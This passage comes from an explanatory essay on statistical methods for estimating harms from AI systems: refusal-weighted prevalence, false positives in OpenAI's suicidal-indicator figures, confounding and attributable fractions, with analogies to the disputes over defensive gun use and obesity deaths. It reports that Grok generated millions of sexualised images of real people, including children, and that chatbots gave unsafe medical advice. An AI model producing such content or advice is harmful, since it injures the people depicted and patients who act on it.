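Even a correct count of pages with wrong Overviews would not show how many people were misled. Chandler cites a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of the visits with a summary.

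EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* notes that Pew did not show that the summaries caused the difference. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found in browsing data from March 2025 that longer searches and questions were more likely to produce an Overview, so searches with and without Overviews were not alike. Better evidence comes from a randomised experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. People therefore seem to stop at the Overview, but click records don't show whether they believed it or ignored it and gave up.

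The total also assumes that people would otherwise have found the right answer, which the study did not test, as The Decoder notes. In one example from the Miami Herald text, Google's Overview found no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entering the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the organisation's own list with his name on it. A user who opened that link would have got the right answer. In another example, the Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. Of its three sources, one didn't give the date, one was vague, and the third gave both years, so a user reading them might well have made the same mistake.

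Xu and colleagues compared the sources on a credibility scale from 0 to 1. The sites Overviews cited averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for everything on the first page of results. But the top result alone averaged 0.78, against 0.74 for the Overviews' sources on the same searches. So an Overview may use better or worse sources than the user would have chosen, depending on how far down the page the user reads. A credible site can also be wrong about a particular fact.

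Suppose, using invented numbers, that users read and believe half of the wrong Overviews, and that ordinary results would have misled them anyway in a third of those cases. The 7 million an hour would then fall to about 2.3 million. A net figure would also subtract the searches in which the Overview was right but the page the user would otherwise have opened was wrong. Most of the remaining errors would probably be harmless ones about matters like album sales.

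### Weighting by prevalence

The AI Overviews estimate applies one error rate to every kind of search. When a benchmark reports failure rates by topic, an estimator can do better by weighting each rate by how often the topic comes up, as Yu and colleagues did for self-harm and hateful content. Their formula is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real chats

For the same model, Claude 3 Haiku, their other two results are:

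sexual content: 0.194 × 0.0593 = 0.0115

violence and extremism: 0.152 × 0.0079 = 0.0012

The model's failure rate was about 1.3 times as high for sexual content as for violence, but sexual content came up 7.5 times as often in real chats. The calibrated frequencies therefore differ almost tenfold, at 11,500 responses per million queries for sexual content and 1,200 for violence.

The paper's appendix is the better source for these figures. The main table gives the correct prevalences but swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results, and the main text repeats the mistake. The error is visible in the row for violence, where 0.194 × 0.0079 is 0.0015, not the printed 0.0115. Copying that row would overstate violent content about tenfold.

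The correct figures still only illustrate the method. Claude 3 Haiku dates from early 2024, and the formula doesn't correct for unusually hard prompts. It also counts every response that isn't a refusal as a failure, so an adult who asks for an erotic story and gets one adds as much to the 0.0115 as someone who gets something dangerous.

### Who appears in public chat logs

Both prevalences come from WildChat, whose creators gave people free use of OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their conversations. The site required no login and had looser usage limits than an ordinary account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that it may therefore have attracted people who wanted to test the model with explicit or prohibited content. If sexual content accounts for 1% of chats on a mainstream service, instead of 5.93%, the calibrated frequency drops from 0.0115 to 0.0019. WildChat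 may underrepresent other topics, since people with suicidal thoughts may not want to describe them in a public dataset.

Counts also differ between releases of the same logs. The largest public release, WildChat-4.8M, contains only conversations without a toxicity flag, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). An estimate of sexual or violent content based on that release would be far too low.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares WildChat with conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream chatbot. Simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot tasks over six months in 2024. In WildChat, they fell from 32% to 17% between its launch in 2023 and September 2024. After that date, the WildChat logs contain huge numbers of prompts built from identical templates, which look more like the output of a program than a person chatting. Because factual questions make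 up a smaller share of WildChat, using it to estimate how many chatbot users are exposed to factual errors would probably give a figure that is much too low.

Public logs are still better than a guess. Forecasts Williams and colleagues made from WildChat correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would do better 64% of the time. Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated 202,590 conversations and gave their age and gender. Donors aren't a random sample either, but researchers can use these details to adjust for some of the differences between donors and the wider population.

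### Messages, conversations and people

A failure rate and the number it multiplies must use the same unit. In July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is about 26 messages per user. OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for signs of suicidal planning or intent gives about 1 million people when applied to those users, but 27 million messages when applied to what they sent.

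A count of "messages" may include the chatbot's replies as well as what users typed, as Hicke and Tomlinson's counts do. If a log has equal numbers of each, multiplying a failure rate per reply by all the messages doubles the estimated number of failures.

Converting a count of conversations into a count of people requires a way to tell which conversations came from the same person. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, has no user identifiers, as *RAW* (2026) notes, so nobody can tell whether ten bad conversations in it involved ten people or one. WildChat has only scrambled internet addresses, but a whole office may share one address, and someone with a phone and a laptop may have two.

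Weekly figures cause a further problem when an estimator wants a yearly total. Multiplying 700 million weekly users by 52 gives 36 billion, more than four times the population of the world, because most of the same people come back each week. The product is a number of person-weeks. To get people, the estimator has to divide by how often each one returns:

people affected in a year = people affected in a week × 52 ÷ average number of weeks in which each affected person appears

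Roughly 1 million users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which multiplied by 52 gives about 55 million person-weeks a year. If each person shows such signs in only one week of the year, 55 million people are affected. If the average is ten weeks, the number is 5.5 million, and if the same people appear every week, it is still about 1 million. The weekly figure is compatible with all three. Using it as the annual total will usually give too low a count, and multiplying it by 52 will usually give too high a count.

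Dividing a total by the number of people is a useful check. AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes. Across that many users, 450 billion wrong answers a year would be 180 each, or roughly one every two days. If Overviews appeared on 13.7% of searches, the figure would be about 25 each, or one every two weeks. Readers can compare these numbers with their own experience, which they can't do with 51 million wrong answers an hour.

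### Concentrated use

Averages such as 26 messages per user don't show how unevenly people use these systems. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of days on which people used Copilot over six months roughly followed a power law, with most people active on a few days and a small group active on very many. In WildChat, they removed 3,099 addresses that had unusually many conversations or appeared to belong to shared networks. These were 0.17% of all addresses but accounted for 21% of conversations. Some were probably offices or programs, so individual use is likely less concentrated.

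Heavy users also use chatbots differently. On Copilot, they wrote more complex messages and did more professional work, and these differences were about ten times as large as the changes in any one person's habits over the six months. A typical conversation therefore does not show how a typical user uses a chatbot.

Applying a rate from a sample of conversations to users can give the wrong number of people when some users have more conversations than others. Suppose 90 people have one conversation a week each and ten people have ten each. The ten heavy users account for 100 of the 190 conversations. If they, and no one else, are emotionally dependent on the chatbot and show it in every conversation, a reviewer will find signs of dependence in 53% of conversations but only 10% of users. Multiplying the number of users by 53% would overstate the number of dependent people about fivefold.

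When a rare failure occurs at random, the number of people affected is close to the number of bad conversations, even if some people use the service heavily. If one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, a service with 10 million conversations a week will have about 1,000 bad ones, and they will involve nearly 1,000 people, because even someone who has 100 conversations has only a 1% chance of getting a bad one. But many failures are not random. If this one happens only to people who are losing touch with reality, and each of them has ten bad conversations a week, the same 1,000 conversations involve only 100 people. Assigning a separate injury to each conversation could then count the same person's breakdown ten times. Assigning each person the risk from a single bad conversation could underestimate the harm, because ten in a week may do far more damage than one.

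## Rare events, false positives and stacked base rates

The people a chatbot is most likely to harm are often a tiny share of its users. To count them, a company has to identify them among hundreds of millions of others, and even a very accurate method will flag many people who aren't in the group.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the press reported 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Newser's headline, *In a Week, 1.2M ChatGPT Users Show Suicidal Intent* (2025), left out "indicators" and "potential", so it presented people whose conversations contained possible signs of suicidal planning or intent as people who intend to kill themselves.

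The multiplication is correct, and the percentage and the user count describe the same people, but the 0.15% is uncertain. OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions and methods improve. It explained in a footnote that detection systems trade off precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, against recall, the share of unsafe conversations that are flagged. The company has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

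The footnote compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose the test is correct for 99% of people who have the disease and 99% of people who don't. Among a million people, 100 have the disease. The test detects 99 of them but also flags 9,999 healthy people, so about 1% of positive results are correct.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Adding the three percentages gives 0.37%, or about 3 million people, but according to another footnote, the categories overlap. If the same people show most of the signs, the number could be as low as 1.2 million.

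### The arithmetic of false positives

Epidemiologists describe a test by its sensitivity, which is the share of true cases that it flags (the same thing as recall), and its specificity, which is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. In these terms, the earlier formula for automated graders gives the share of people that a test flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

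Suppose that 0.05% of weekly users really do express suicidal plans or intent, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Then:

0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.001 × 0.9995 = 0.00145, or 0.145%

Suppose, as an invented example, that about 400,000 of 800 million users are true cases. A classifier that correctly flags 360,000 of them, misses 40,000 and wrongly flags 800,000 other users would flag about 0.145% of all users. That share is almost the same as OpenAI's figure, but only 31% of the flagged users are true cases. The same problem occurs in content moderation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of content breaks the rules, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest makes about half of the detections false.

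Solving for prevalence gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI graders:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies it to a flagged share of 0.15% and 800 million users.

| Specificity | True cases if sensitivity is 90% | True cases if sensitivity is 50% |
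|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 440,000 | 800,000 |
| 99.95% | 890,000 | 1.6 million |
| 99.99% | 1.2 million | 2.2 million |
| 100% | 1.3 million | 2.4 million |

OpenAI's post gives neither error rate and doesn't mention whether the company had already corrected the 0.15% for them, so outsiders can't tell which row applies. The company would also need a lot of data to find out. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags ten of 10,000 users known to be at no risk, which suggests a specificity of 99.9%. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 in 10,000, so the corrected prevalence could be anything from zero to about 0.11%.

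The labelled sample also has to resemble the population the estimate covers, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out. A classifier that rarely errs on transcripts from a crisis service may do much worse on ordinary chats, which include song lyrics, crime novels and psychology homework.

False alarms also accumulate over a week. Suppose the system checks each message separately and counts a user if it flags any of their messages. The average user sends about 26 messages a week, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 messages would wrongly flag about 0.26% of users, or 2 million people, which is more than the total OpenAI reported. If the company counts this way, its system must either have a lower false-positive rate or repeatedly flag the same people by mistake, for example by flagging every draft that a crime novelist pastes in.

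### Missed cases

Missed cases push the estimate the other way. Cases can be missed because some users only hint at what they intend and others say nothing about it. In the table, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 50% nearly doubles the number of true cases.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns when checking the work of automated transaction agents. If a judge like that reports defects in 10% of cases, correcting for its errors puts the true share between 29% and 56%, a range the paper offers as an order-of-magnitude illustration. If the judge reports no defects, the correction is useless, because there may be no defects or the judge may have missed them all. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when a judge is only slightly better than chance,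 because its denominator is then close to zero.

For rare events, it is often easier to have people check the flagged cases than to measure specificity to the second decimal place. The estimate is then:

prevalence = flagged share × share of flags that reviewers confirm ÷ sensitivity

In the example above, that is 0.145% × 0.31 ÷ 0.9, or 0.05%. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users would measure the 31% to within about three percentage points. In the Ash audit, clinicians confirmed a risk in only 80 of the 344 flagged conversations they read, so this kind of review can change a total a great deal. To find the cases that the classifier missed, reviewers have to search a large sample of unflagged conversations.

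### The defensive gun use dispute

Survey researchers argued over the same problem in the 1990s. The criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz telephoned 4,977 randomly selected Americans and asked whether they had used a gun to defend themselves. About 1.33% said they had in the past year, which scales up to about 2.5 million people. A much larger government survey of crime victims implied only about 100,000 defensive gun uses a year.

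The 1.33% comes to about 66 respondents, each of whom represented nearly 39,000 Americans. In 1997 the public health researcher David Hemenway argued that such surveys tend to overestimate rare events, and he compared this one to polls in which people report contact with alien spacecraft. More than 4,900 respondents had no gun use to report, so they could only err by reporting one that hadn't happened, while very few had a real one to hide. In one of Hemenway's examples, two respondents had used a gun, but 1.3% of the others said they had. This produced 64 false reports and an estimate 33 times too high.

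Kleck and Gertz (1997), in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, replied to Hemenway that every survey has false positives, and that what matters is whether they outnumber the false negatives. Hemenway had measured neither. Inventing a gun use took as many as 19 consistent answers, whereas hiding a real one took only a "no". Many people who had used a gun had a reason to hide it, because they possessed the gun illegally.

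They offered an example of their own. Out of 5,000 respondents, 96 have used a gun in self-defence and half of them deny it, while ten others invent an incident. The true rate is 1.92%, and the survey understates it. (They give the measured rate in this example as 1.32%, in line with their real survey, but 58 positive answers out of 5,000 is 1.16%.)

There is good evidence that people hide illegal behaviour. In one study of 114 people under arrest, 85 tested positive for cocaine, and 61 of those had denied using it. None of the 29 who tested negative had claimed to use it, but this is weak evidence about false positives, because only those 29 could have made a false claim. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 10%. A rate of 1% would be enough to account for 50 of the 66 positive answers in the gun survey.

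Kleck and Gertz also cited a later national survey that gave 2.45 million, very close to their own figure. But *Defensive Gun Uses*, a paper on that survey, warns that a small proportion of false reports can produce a large overestimate, even if every true gun user conceals the event. Two telephone surveys that ask strangers similar questions will probably get similar false reports, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error.

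The government survey avoids many false positives by asking only people who have already reported a crime how they protected themselves. But it produces more false negatives because it misses anyone who doesn't mention the crime, and Kleck and Gertz objected that it never asks directly about guns. Hemenway also pointed out that the telephone survey implied more defensive gun uses during burglaries than there were burglaries of occupied homes in the government's count. Kleck and Gertz answered that the government's count was incomplete, and that about 40 burglary incidents were too few for a separate estimate.

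The 2.5 million estimate depends on a false-positive rate well below 1%, which Kleck and Gertz had not measured directly, although Hemenway did not prove that the true number was small. A larger sample would not have helped, because the number of false reports would have grown with it. For the same reason, OpenAI's large number of users doesn't make the 0.15% figure more reliable.

### Multiplying rates from different populations

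In a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a different estimate. According to Fortune, he said that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week, and that if 10% of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 may have talked to it and still killed themselves. Altman presented this as a missed opportunity, saying, "We probably didn't save their lives."

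The first number is about right. The World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year comes to 13,800 a week. The 10% is much less certain. It is roughly ChatGPT's share of the world's population, and applying it to people who die by suicide assumes that they use ChatGPT as often as everyone else. This is base-rate stacking, which means multiplying rates taken from different populations as if they applied, independently, to the same people. The correct formula is:

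deaths among users = all deaths × share of the people who died who had used ChatGPT

That share could be well below 10%, since many people who die by suicide are old or live in places where few people use chatbots. It could also be well above that if people in distress turn to chatbots more than others do. At 3% the total would be 450 a week, and at 30% it would be 4,500. To measure the share, researchers would have to look at the phones or account records of a sample of people who had died, and decide whether a "user" is someone who used ChatGPT that week or at any time.

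Using ChatGPT also doesn't mean talking to it about suicide, since a person may have used it only to translate letters. Multiplying the 1,500 by OpenAI's 0.15% to allow for this gives about two people a week. That is almost certainly far too low, because people close to suicide are much more likely than the average user to have such conversations. Stacking rates can therefore understate a total as well as inflate it.

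Even a correct total would count only the people who used ChatGPT and died. Altman's assumptions would give 1,500 such deaths a week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The same calculation for a product that half the world uses would give 7,500. The total doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to any of these deaths or prevented others.

### Comparing users with the general population

In a US government survey, about 5% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year. A reader who uses that figure to judge whether 0.15% is high or low might conclude that ChatGPT's users are unusually well, or that OpenAI's system misses nearly everyone at risk.

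OpenAI's figure covers a week and the survey covers a year, so neither conclusion follows. Depending on how often the same users reappear, 0.15% a week could amount to between 0.15% and 7.8% over a year, and the survey's 5% falls within that range.

The survey also measured serious thoughts of suicide, while OpenAI counted a narrower category, explicit signs of planning or intent. OpenAI's own figures are hard to compare with each other, because its estimate that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent includes implicit signs, which its estimate for users leaves out. Every survey respondent is also asked about suicidal thoughts, whereas chat data only cover people who bring the subject up.

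A fair comparison would need users and non-users of similar age, sex and country who answer the same question about the same period. OpenAI could ask a random sample of its users that question and, with their permission, compare their answers with what its system detected in their conversations. This second comparison would also roughly measure the system's sensitivity and specificity.

### A random sample of Grok's images

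An estimator can avoid stacking rates by taking a random sample of a system's real output and checking it. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of people into sexualised images, which Grok then posted publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts, which were 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 that depicted children:

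12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million = about 3.0 million

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million = about 23,300

The sample came from the same images as the total, so the calculation needs no assumption about how two populations overlap. Random variation in the sample changes the 3 million figure by only about 1% in either direction.

Other researchers still got very different figures. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and applied the resulting 41% share to 4.4 million images posted over nine days.

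Most of the gap between the newspaper's 1.8 million and CCDH's 3 million comes from what each group counted. CCDH included men and children as well as women, and it covered two more days. Its figure for women alone was almost two million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, which is close to 1.8 million. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found that 53% of a third sample of 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal clothing and that 81% of these showed women. That is 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41%.

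A narrower definition lowers the share much further. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a non-consensual intimate image and Grok complied. The researchers reviewed every flagged conversation by hand and confirmed 1,526 out of 50,041, or 3.05%. This is about a twentieth of CCDH's 65%, but both figures could be correct, because CCDH counted any image that showed someone in revealing clothing, such as swimwear. The researchers also excluded 1,436 conversations because they could no longer retrieve the images. If all of these had met the definition, the share would have been 5.8%. The excluded conversations may well have contained a higher proportion of such cases, since people are more likely to delete or report the worst images.

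CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so it couldn't tell which images were edited photographs of real people or whether those people had consented. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) still describes all 3 million images as non-consensual.

The rate also applies only to the days that CCDH sampled. CCDH's total works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute, which would be about 100 million a year if that rate continued. But X restricted the feature in January, and AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. On the other hand, the samples from X leave out images made privately on Grok's own website and app, where AI Forensics found more explicit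 images.

### Why the smaller count is more fragile

CCDH's estimate for images of children is based on 101 images, so each one adds about 231 images to the total. The sampling range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000, or about 20% either way, compared with 1% for the larger category.

Classification errors could distort the estimates more. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), CCDH classified the images with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95%. An F1 score combines precision and recall. If both were 95% for sexualised images, the model would have wrongly flagged about 650 images in the sample and missed about 650 others, so the total of 3 million would hardly change. For the rare category, wrongly flagging 0.5% of the sample would create 100 false cases, about as many as CCDH reported in the sample.

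CCDH therefore checked by hand every image it counted as depicting a child, and kept only those in which the person was clearly under 18. This should remove most false positives, but it can't recover images the model missed, and it leaves out people whose age is unclear. Sampling error aside, the estimate of 23,000 is more likely to be too low than too high.

An AI model judged that 2% of Bouchaud's 20,000 images, or about 400, depicted someone aged 18 or younger, and manual review confirmed 30 of those as sexualised. The others were not necessarily errors, since the 2% also includes ordinary pictures of young people. Applying the 2% to CCDH's 4.6 million images as if it were the share of sexualised images of children would give 92,000. Applying the share confirmed by manual review would give about 6,900.

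The difference between 30 and 101 confirmed images, in two samples of the same size, is too large to be due to chance. The two groups used different models and definitions, and Bouchaud's sample ended on 1 January, when the surge in image requests had just begun.

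## Whether the AI system caused the harm

Grok made all of its images, so nobody had to show that it caused them. But a count of injuries, illnesses or deaths among an AI system's users doesn't show how many the system caused. Published totals often merge three claims: that the harm followed AI use, that AI use contributed to it, and that the harm would not have happened without it.

If a man with chest pain waits a day because a chatbot tells him to, then dies of a heart attack, his death followed AI use. If the wait damaged his heart further, the advice contributed to his death. But he would still have died without the chatbot if he was going to wait anyway, or if even intensive care could not have saved him.

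The first claim requires only a record of who used which AI system, and Altman's estimate of 1,500 suicides a week among ChatGPT users supports only that claim. A regulatory impact assessment needs the third claim, because regulating an AI system can't prevent harm that would have happened without it.

Headlines often skip from the first claim to the third. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, Harrison Dupré (2026) described a paper that linked extensive chatbot use to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms and suicidal acts. The headline said that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harm, but a link would also appear if people who were already unwell used chatbots more.

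### Distressed people who seek out chatbots

Confounding occurs when something else affects both who uses a chatbot and who comes to harm. A depressed person who can't sleep may well start talking to a chatbot at night, and depression raises the risk of suicide whether or not the chatbot does.

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone's risk of a mental health crisis. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 100,000 people in a population of one million are in distress, and 1% of them will have a crisis this year, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. Of the people in distress, 30% use the chatbot, compared with 10% of everyone else.

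| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| People in distress | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Other people | 90,000 | 810,000 |
| Crises in a year | 390 | 1,510 |
| Crises per 1,000 people | 3.25 | 1.72 |

Users have 1.9 times the risk of non-users, even though the chatbot harms nobody. An analyst who compared distressed users with distressed non-users would find the same 1% risk in both groups. Analysts can rarely measure distress that well, so some confounding usually remains after they adjust for distress. Confounding can also hide harm. If young, healthy people take up a medical chatbot first, they may have fewer emergencies than non-users even if its advice is bad.

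There is some evidence that distress leads to heavy chatbot use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression in the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots in the second, but early dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The direction of the effect is still uncertain, since a pooled analysis of 21 papers in the same review found that loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other.

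A randomised trial avoids the problem because chance decides who gets the chatbot, so both groups should contain about as many distressed people. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial with 400 people from US ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a young baby. Half received access to a maternal health chatbot and half received children's books every month. After a year, the two groups' average anxiety scores differed by 0.10 points on a 21-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.96. Among the people with access, however, those who used the chatbot more were more anxious. Someone with only the users' data might have blamed the chatbot for this. Yesil notes that nobody can tell whether anxious people sought out the chatbot or whether it made them more anxious.

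A trial with 981 participants showed the same split. Diel and colleagues report that the conditions researchers assigned had no significant effect, whereas people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The trial compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, and *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that no group abstained. The trial therefore couldn't show the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one.

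### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists convert a difference in risk into a number of cases with the attributable fraction, the share of cases of a harm that would not have occurred without the exposure:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of the population exposed, and RR, the relative risk, is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. If the unexposed risk is set to 1, the average risk in the whole population is 1 + p(RR − 1), of which the exposure adds p(RR − 1).

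The table assumes that 100,000 people suffer some harm in a year and that 10% of the population uses a chatbot.

| Relative risk | Cases among chatbot users | Cases due to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14,290 | 4,760 caused |
| 1.05 | 10,450 | 500 caused |
| 0.9 | 9,090 | 1,010 prevented |

At a relative risk of 0.9, the chatbot lowers each user's risk by a tenth, and there would have been 101,010 cases without it. Simply counting the victims who had used the chatbot would still give more than 9,000 in every row, including the last.

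Small differences in the relative risk can change the total substantially. Most observational studies can't reliably distinguish a relative risk of 1.05 from one of 0.9, because modest confounding could account for the difference. In the invented example about distress, p is 12% and the relative risk is 1.9, so the formula attributes about 180 of the 1,900 crises to the chatbot, even though it caused none of them.

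The result is also a net figure. A relative risk of 1 could mean that the chatbot affected nobody, or that it caused 500 deaths and prevented 500 others. A company would want to know which, because it might be able to fix whatever caused the 500 deaths without losing the benefit. A trial that compares only group averages can't distinguish these cases. Estimators with evidence on both should report harms caused and harms prevented as well as the difference.

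### Causes that add up to more than 100%

An attributable fraction is the share of cases that would have been avoided without a given cause. It can't be read as a share of the blame, because the fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%. Suppose 100 people die because they reached hospital too late. In 60 cases, the delay required both a chatbot's advice to wait and a closed local clinic. The advice alone was enough to cause the delay in 10 cases, and the closed clinic alone was enough in the other 30. Better advice would have saved 70 people and an open clinic would have saved 90, so the attributable fractions are 70% and 90%. They add up to 160% because the 60 people whom either change would have saved are counted in both.

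The fractions can also add up to less than 100%. If the advice and the closed clinic would each have been enough to cause the deaths alone, removing only one of them would have saved nobody, so both fractions are zero. Yet both may have contributed, so the number of deaths AI contributed to can be very different from the number better AI would have prevented. Anyone who adds up separate totals for chatbots, social media and poor access to care is likely to count some deaths more than once.

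### The dispute over obesity deaths

In 2004 Ali Mokdad and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that poor diet and physical inactivity had killed 400,000 Americans in 2000, compared with 435,000 killed by tobacco. The press usually described the first figure as deaths from obesity, which seemed about to overtake smoking. In January 2005 Mokdad and colleagues corrected a calculation error, and the estimate fell to 365,000. Three months later another CDC researcher, Katherine Flegal, and her colleagues estimated that obesity had caused about 112,000 deaths, with a 95% interval from 54,000 to 170,000. They found about 86,000 fewer deaths than expected among people who were overweight but not obese.

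Both teams combined the share of Americans in each weight group with a relative risk of death for that group. Mokdad and colleagues took their relative risks from six older long-term studies, some of which used self-reported height and weight. Flegal and colleagues used three national surveys, begun between 1971 and 1988, in which staff measured the participants and later traced who had died. They also let the relative risk vary with age. Obesity raises the risk of death proportionally less in old age, when most people die, so using a single relative risk for all adults tends to overestimate deaths from obesity.

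Flegal and colleagues had also objected that earlier researchers put relative risks adjusted for confounders such as age into the version of the attributable fraction given above, which is biased when confounding is present. With adjusted relative risks, the correct version is the share of *cases* who were exposed, multiplied by (RR − 1) ÷ RR.

Critics at Harvard argued that the lower estimate was confounded by smoking and serious illness, which make people thin and also kill them. A comparison group of thinner people can therefore look unhealthy and hide some of the harm of obesity. Flegal and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2007 to allow for smoking and existing illness and found that the adjustment made little difference, but some critics were not satisfied.

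The two sides agreed on how many Americans died each year and broadly agreed on how many were obese. If 30% of adults are obese and 2.4 million people die, a relative risk of 1.2 gives about 136,000 attributable deaths and a relative risk of 1.5 gives about 313,000. Epidemiologists had decades of data on body weight and still disagreed by about this much. AI companies can count their users fairly precisely, but no relative risk for chatbots is nearly as well supported as either side's figure for obesity.

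### Deaths from medical error

In 2016, Martin Makary and Michael Daniel estimated that medical error kills 251,000 hospital patients a year in the United States, which would make it the third leading cause of death. They averaged the death rates from four earlier studies to get 0.71% of admissions, then multiplied that by 35.4 million admissions. Three of the four studies found only 35 deaths between them, and the fourth relied on billing records.

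The estimate has worse problems than the small number of deaths. In one of the studies, by the US health department's inspector general, reviewers judged whether harmful events contributed to a death, not whether the patient would otherwise have lived. For two studies, Makary and Daniel multiplied the deaths by the share of all harmful events that reviewers considered preventable. This assumes fatal events are as preventable as other harmful events, although patients who die are often much sicker to begin with.

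In 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer examined what would have happened to such patients with better care. They asked 14 physicians to review the records of 111 patients who had died in seven US veterans' hospitals. The physicians judged that better care could at least possibly have prevented about 23% of the deaths, and probably or definitely would have prevented 6%. After accounting for each patient's life expectancy and for disagreement among the reviewers, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients, or about one per 10,000 admissions, would have lived three months or more in good cognitive health with the best care.

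So the same records supported 23%, 6% or 0.5%, depending on the question. One patient per 10,000 admissions would be about 3,500 patients a year nationally, a seventieth of Makary and Daniel's figure. That is probably too low as a count of preventable deaths, because it excludes anyone who would have lived only two months longer with better care. The sample of 111 veterans is also narrow. In 2020 Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues pooled studies in which reviewers had examined deaths directly, and estimated about 22,000 preventable hospital deaths a year.

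Like the hospital reviewers, lawyers and journalists who read the chat logs of people who have died know how the case ended, and they can usually find a bad reply if there is one. But they can't tell from the log what the person would have done without the chatbot, and they can rarely tell how ill the person already was.

### Unsafe answers to medical questions

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025; published in npj Digital Medicine, February 2026), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues asked four chatbots 222 questions in late 2024 and had physicians rate the 888 answers. The physicians marked an answer unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. The unsafe share ranged from 5.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.5% for GPT-4o.

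Some of the answers were dangerous only for certain people. When asked how to get mucus out of a child's throat, GPT-4o suggested water, soup or herbal tea without asking the child's age. That advice is reasonable for a five-year-old but can kill a small baby. The number of injuries from that answer therefore depends on how many of the people who ask have a small baby, and how many of those would give the baby water.

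Draelos and colleagues estimated a monthly total from the lowest of the four rates:

43 million questions × 5% = more than 2 million unsafe answers

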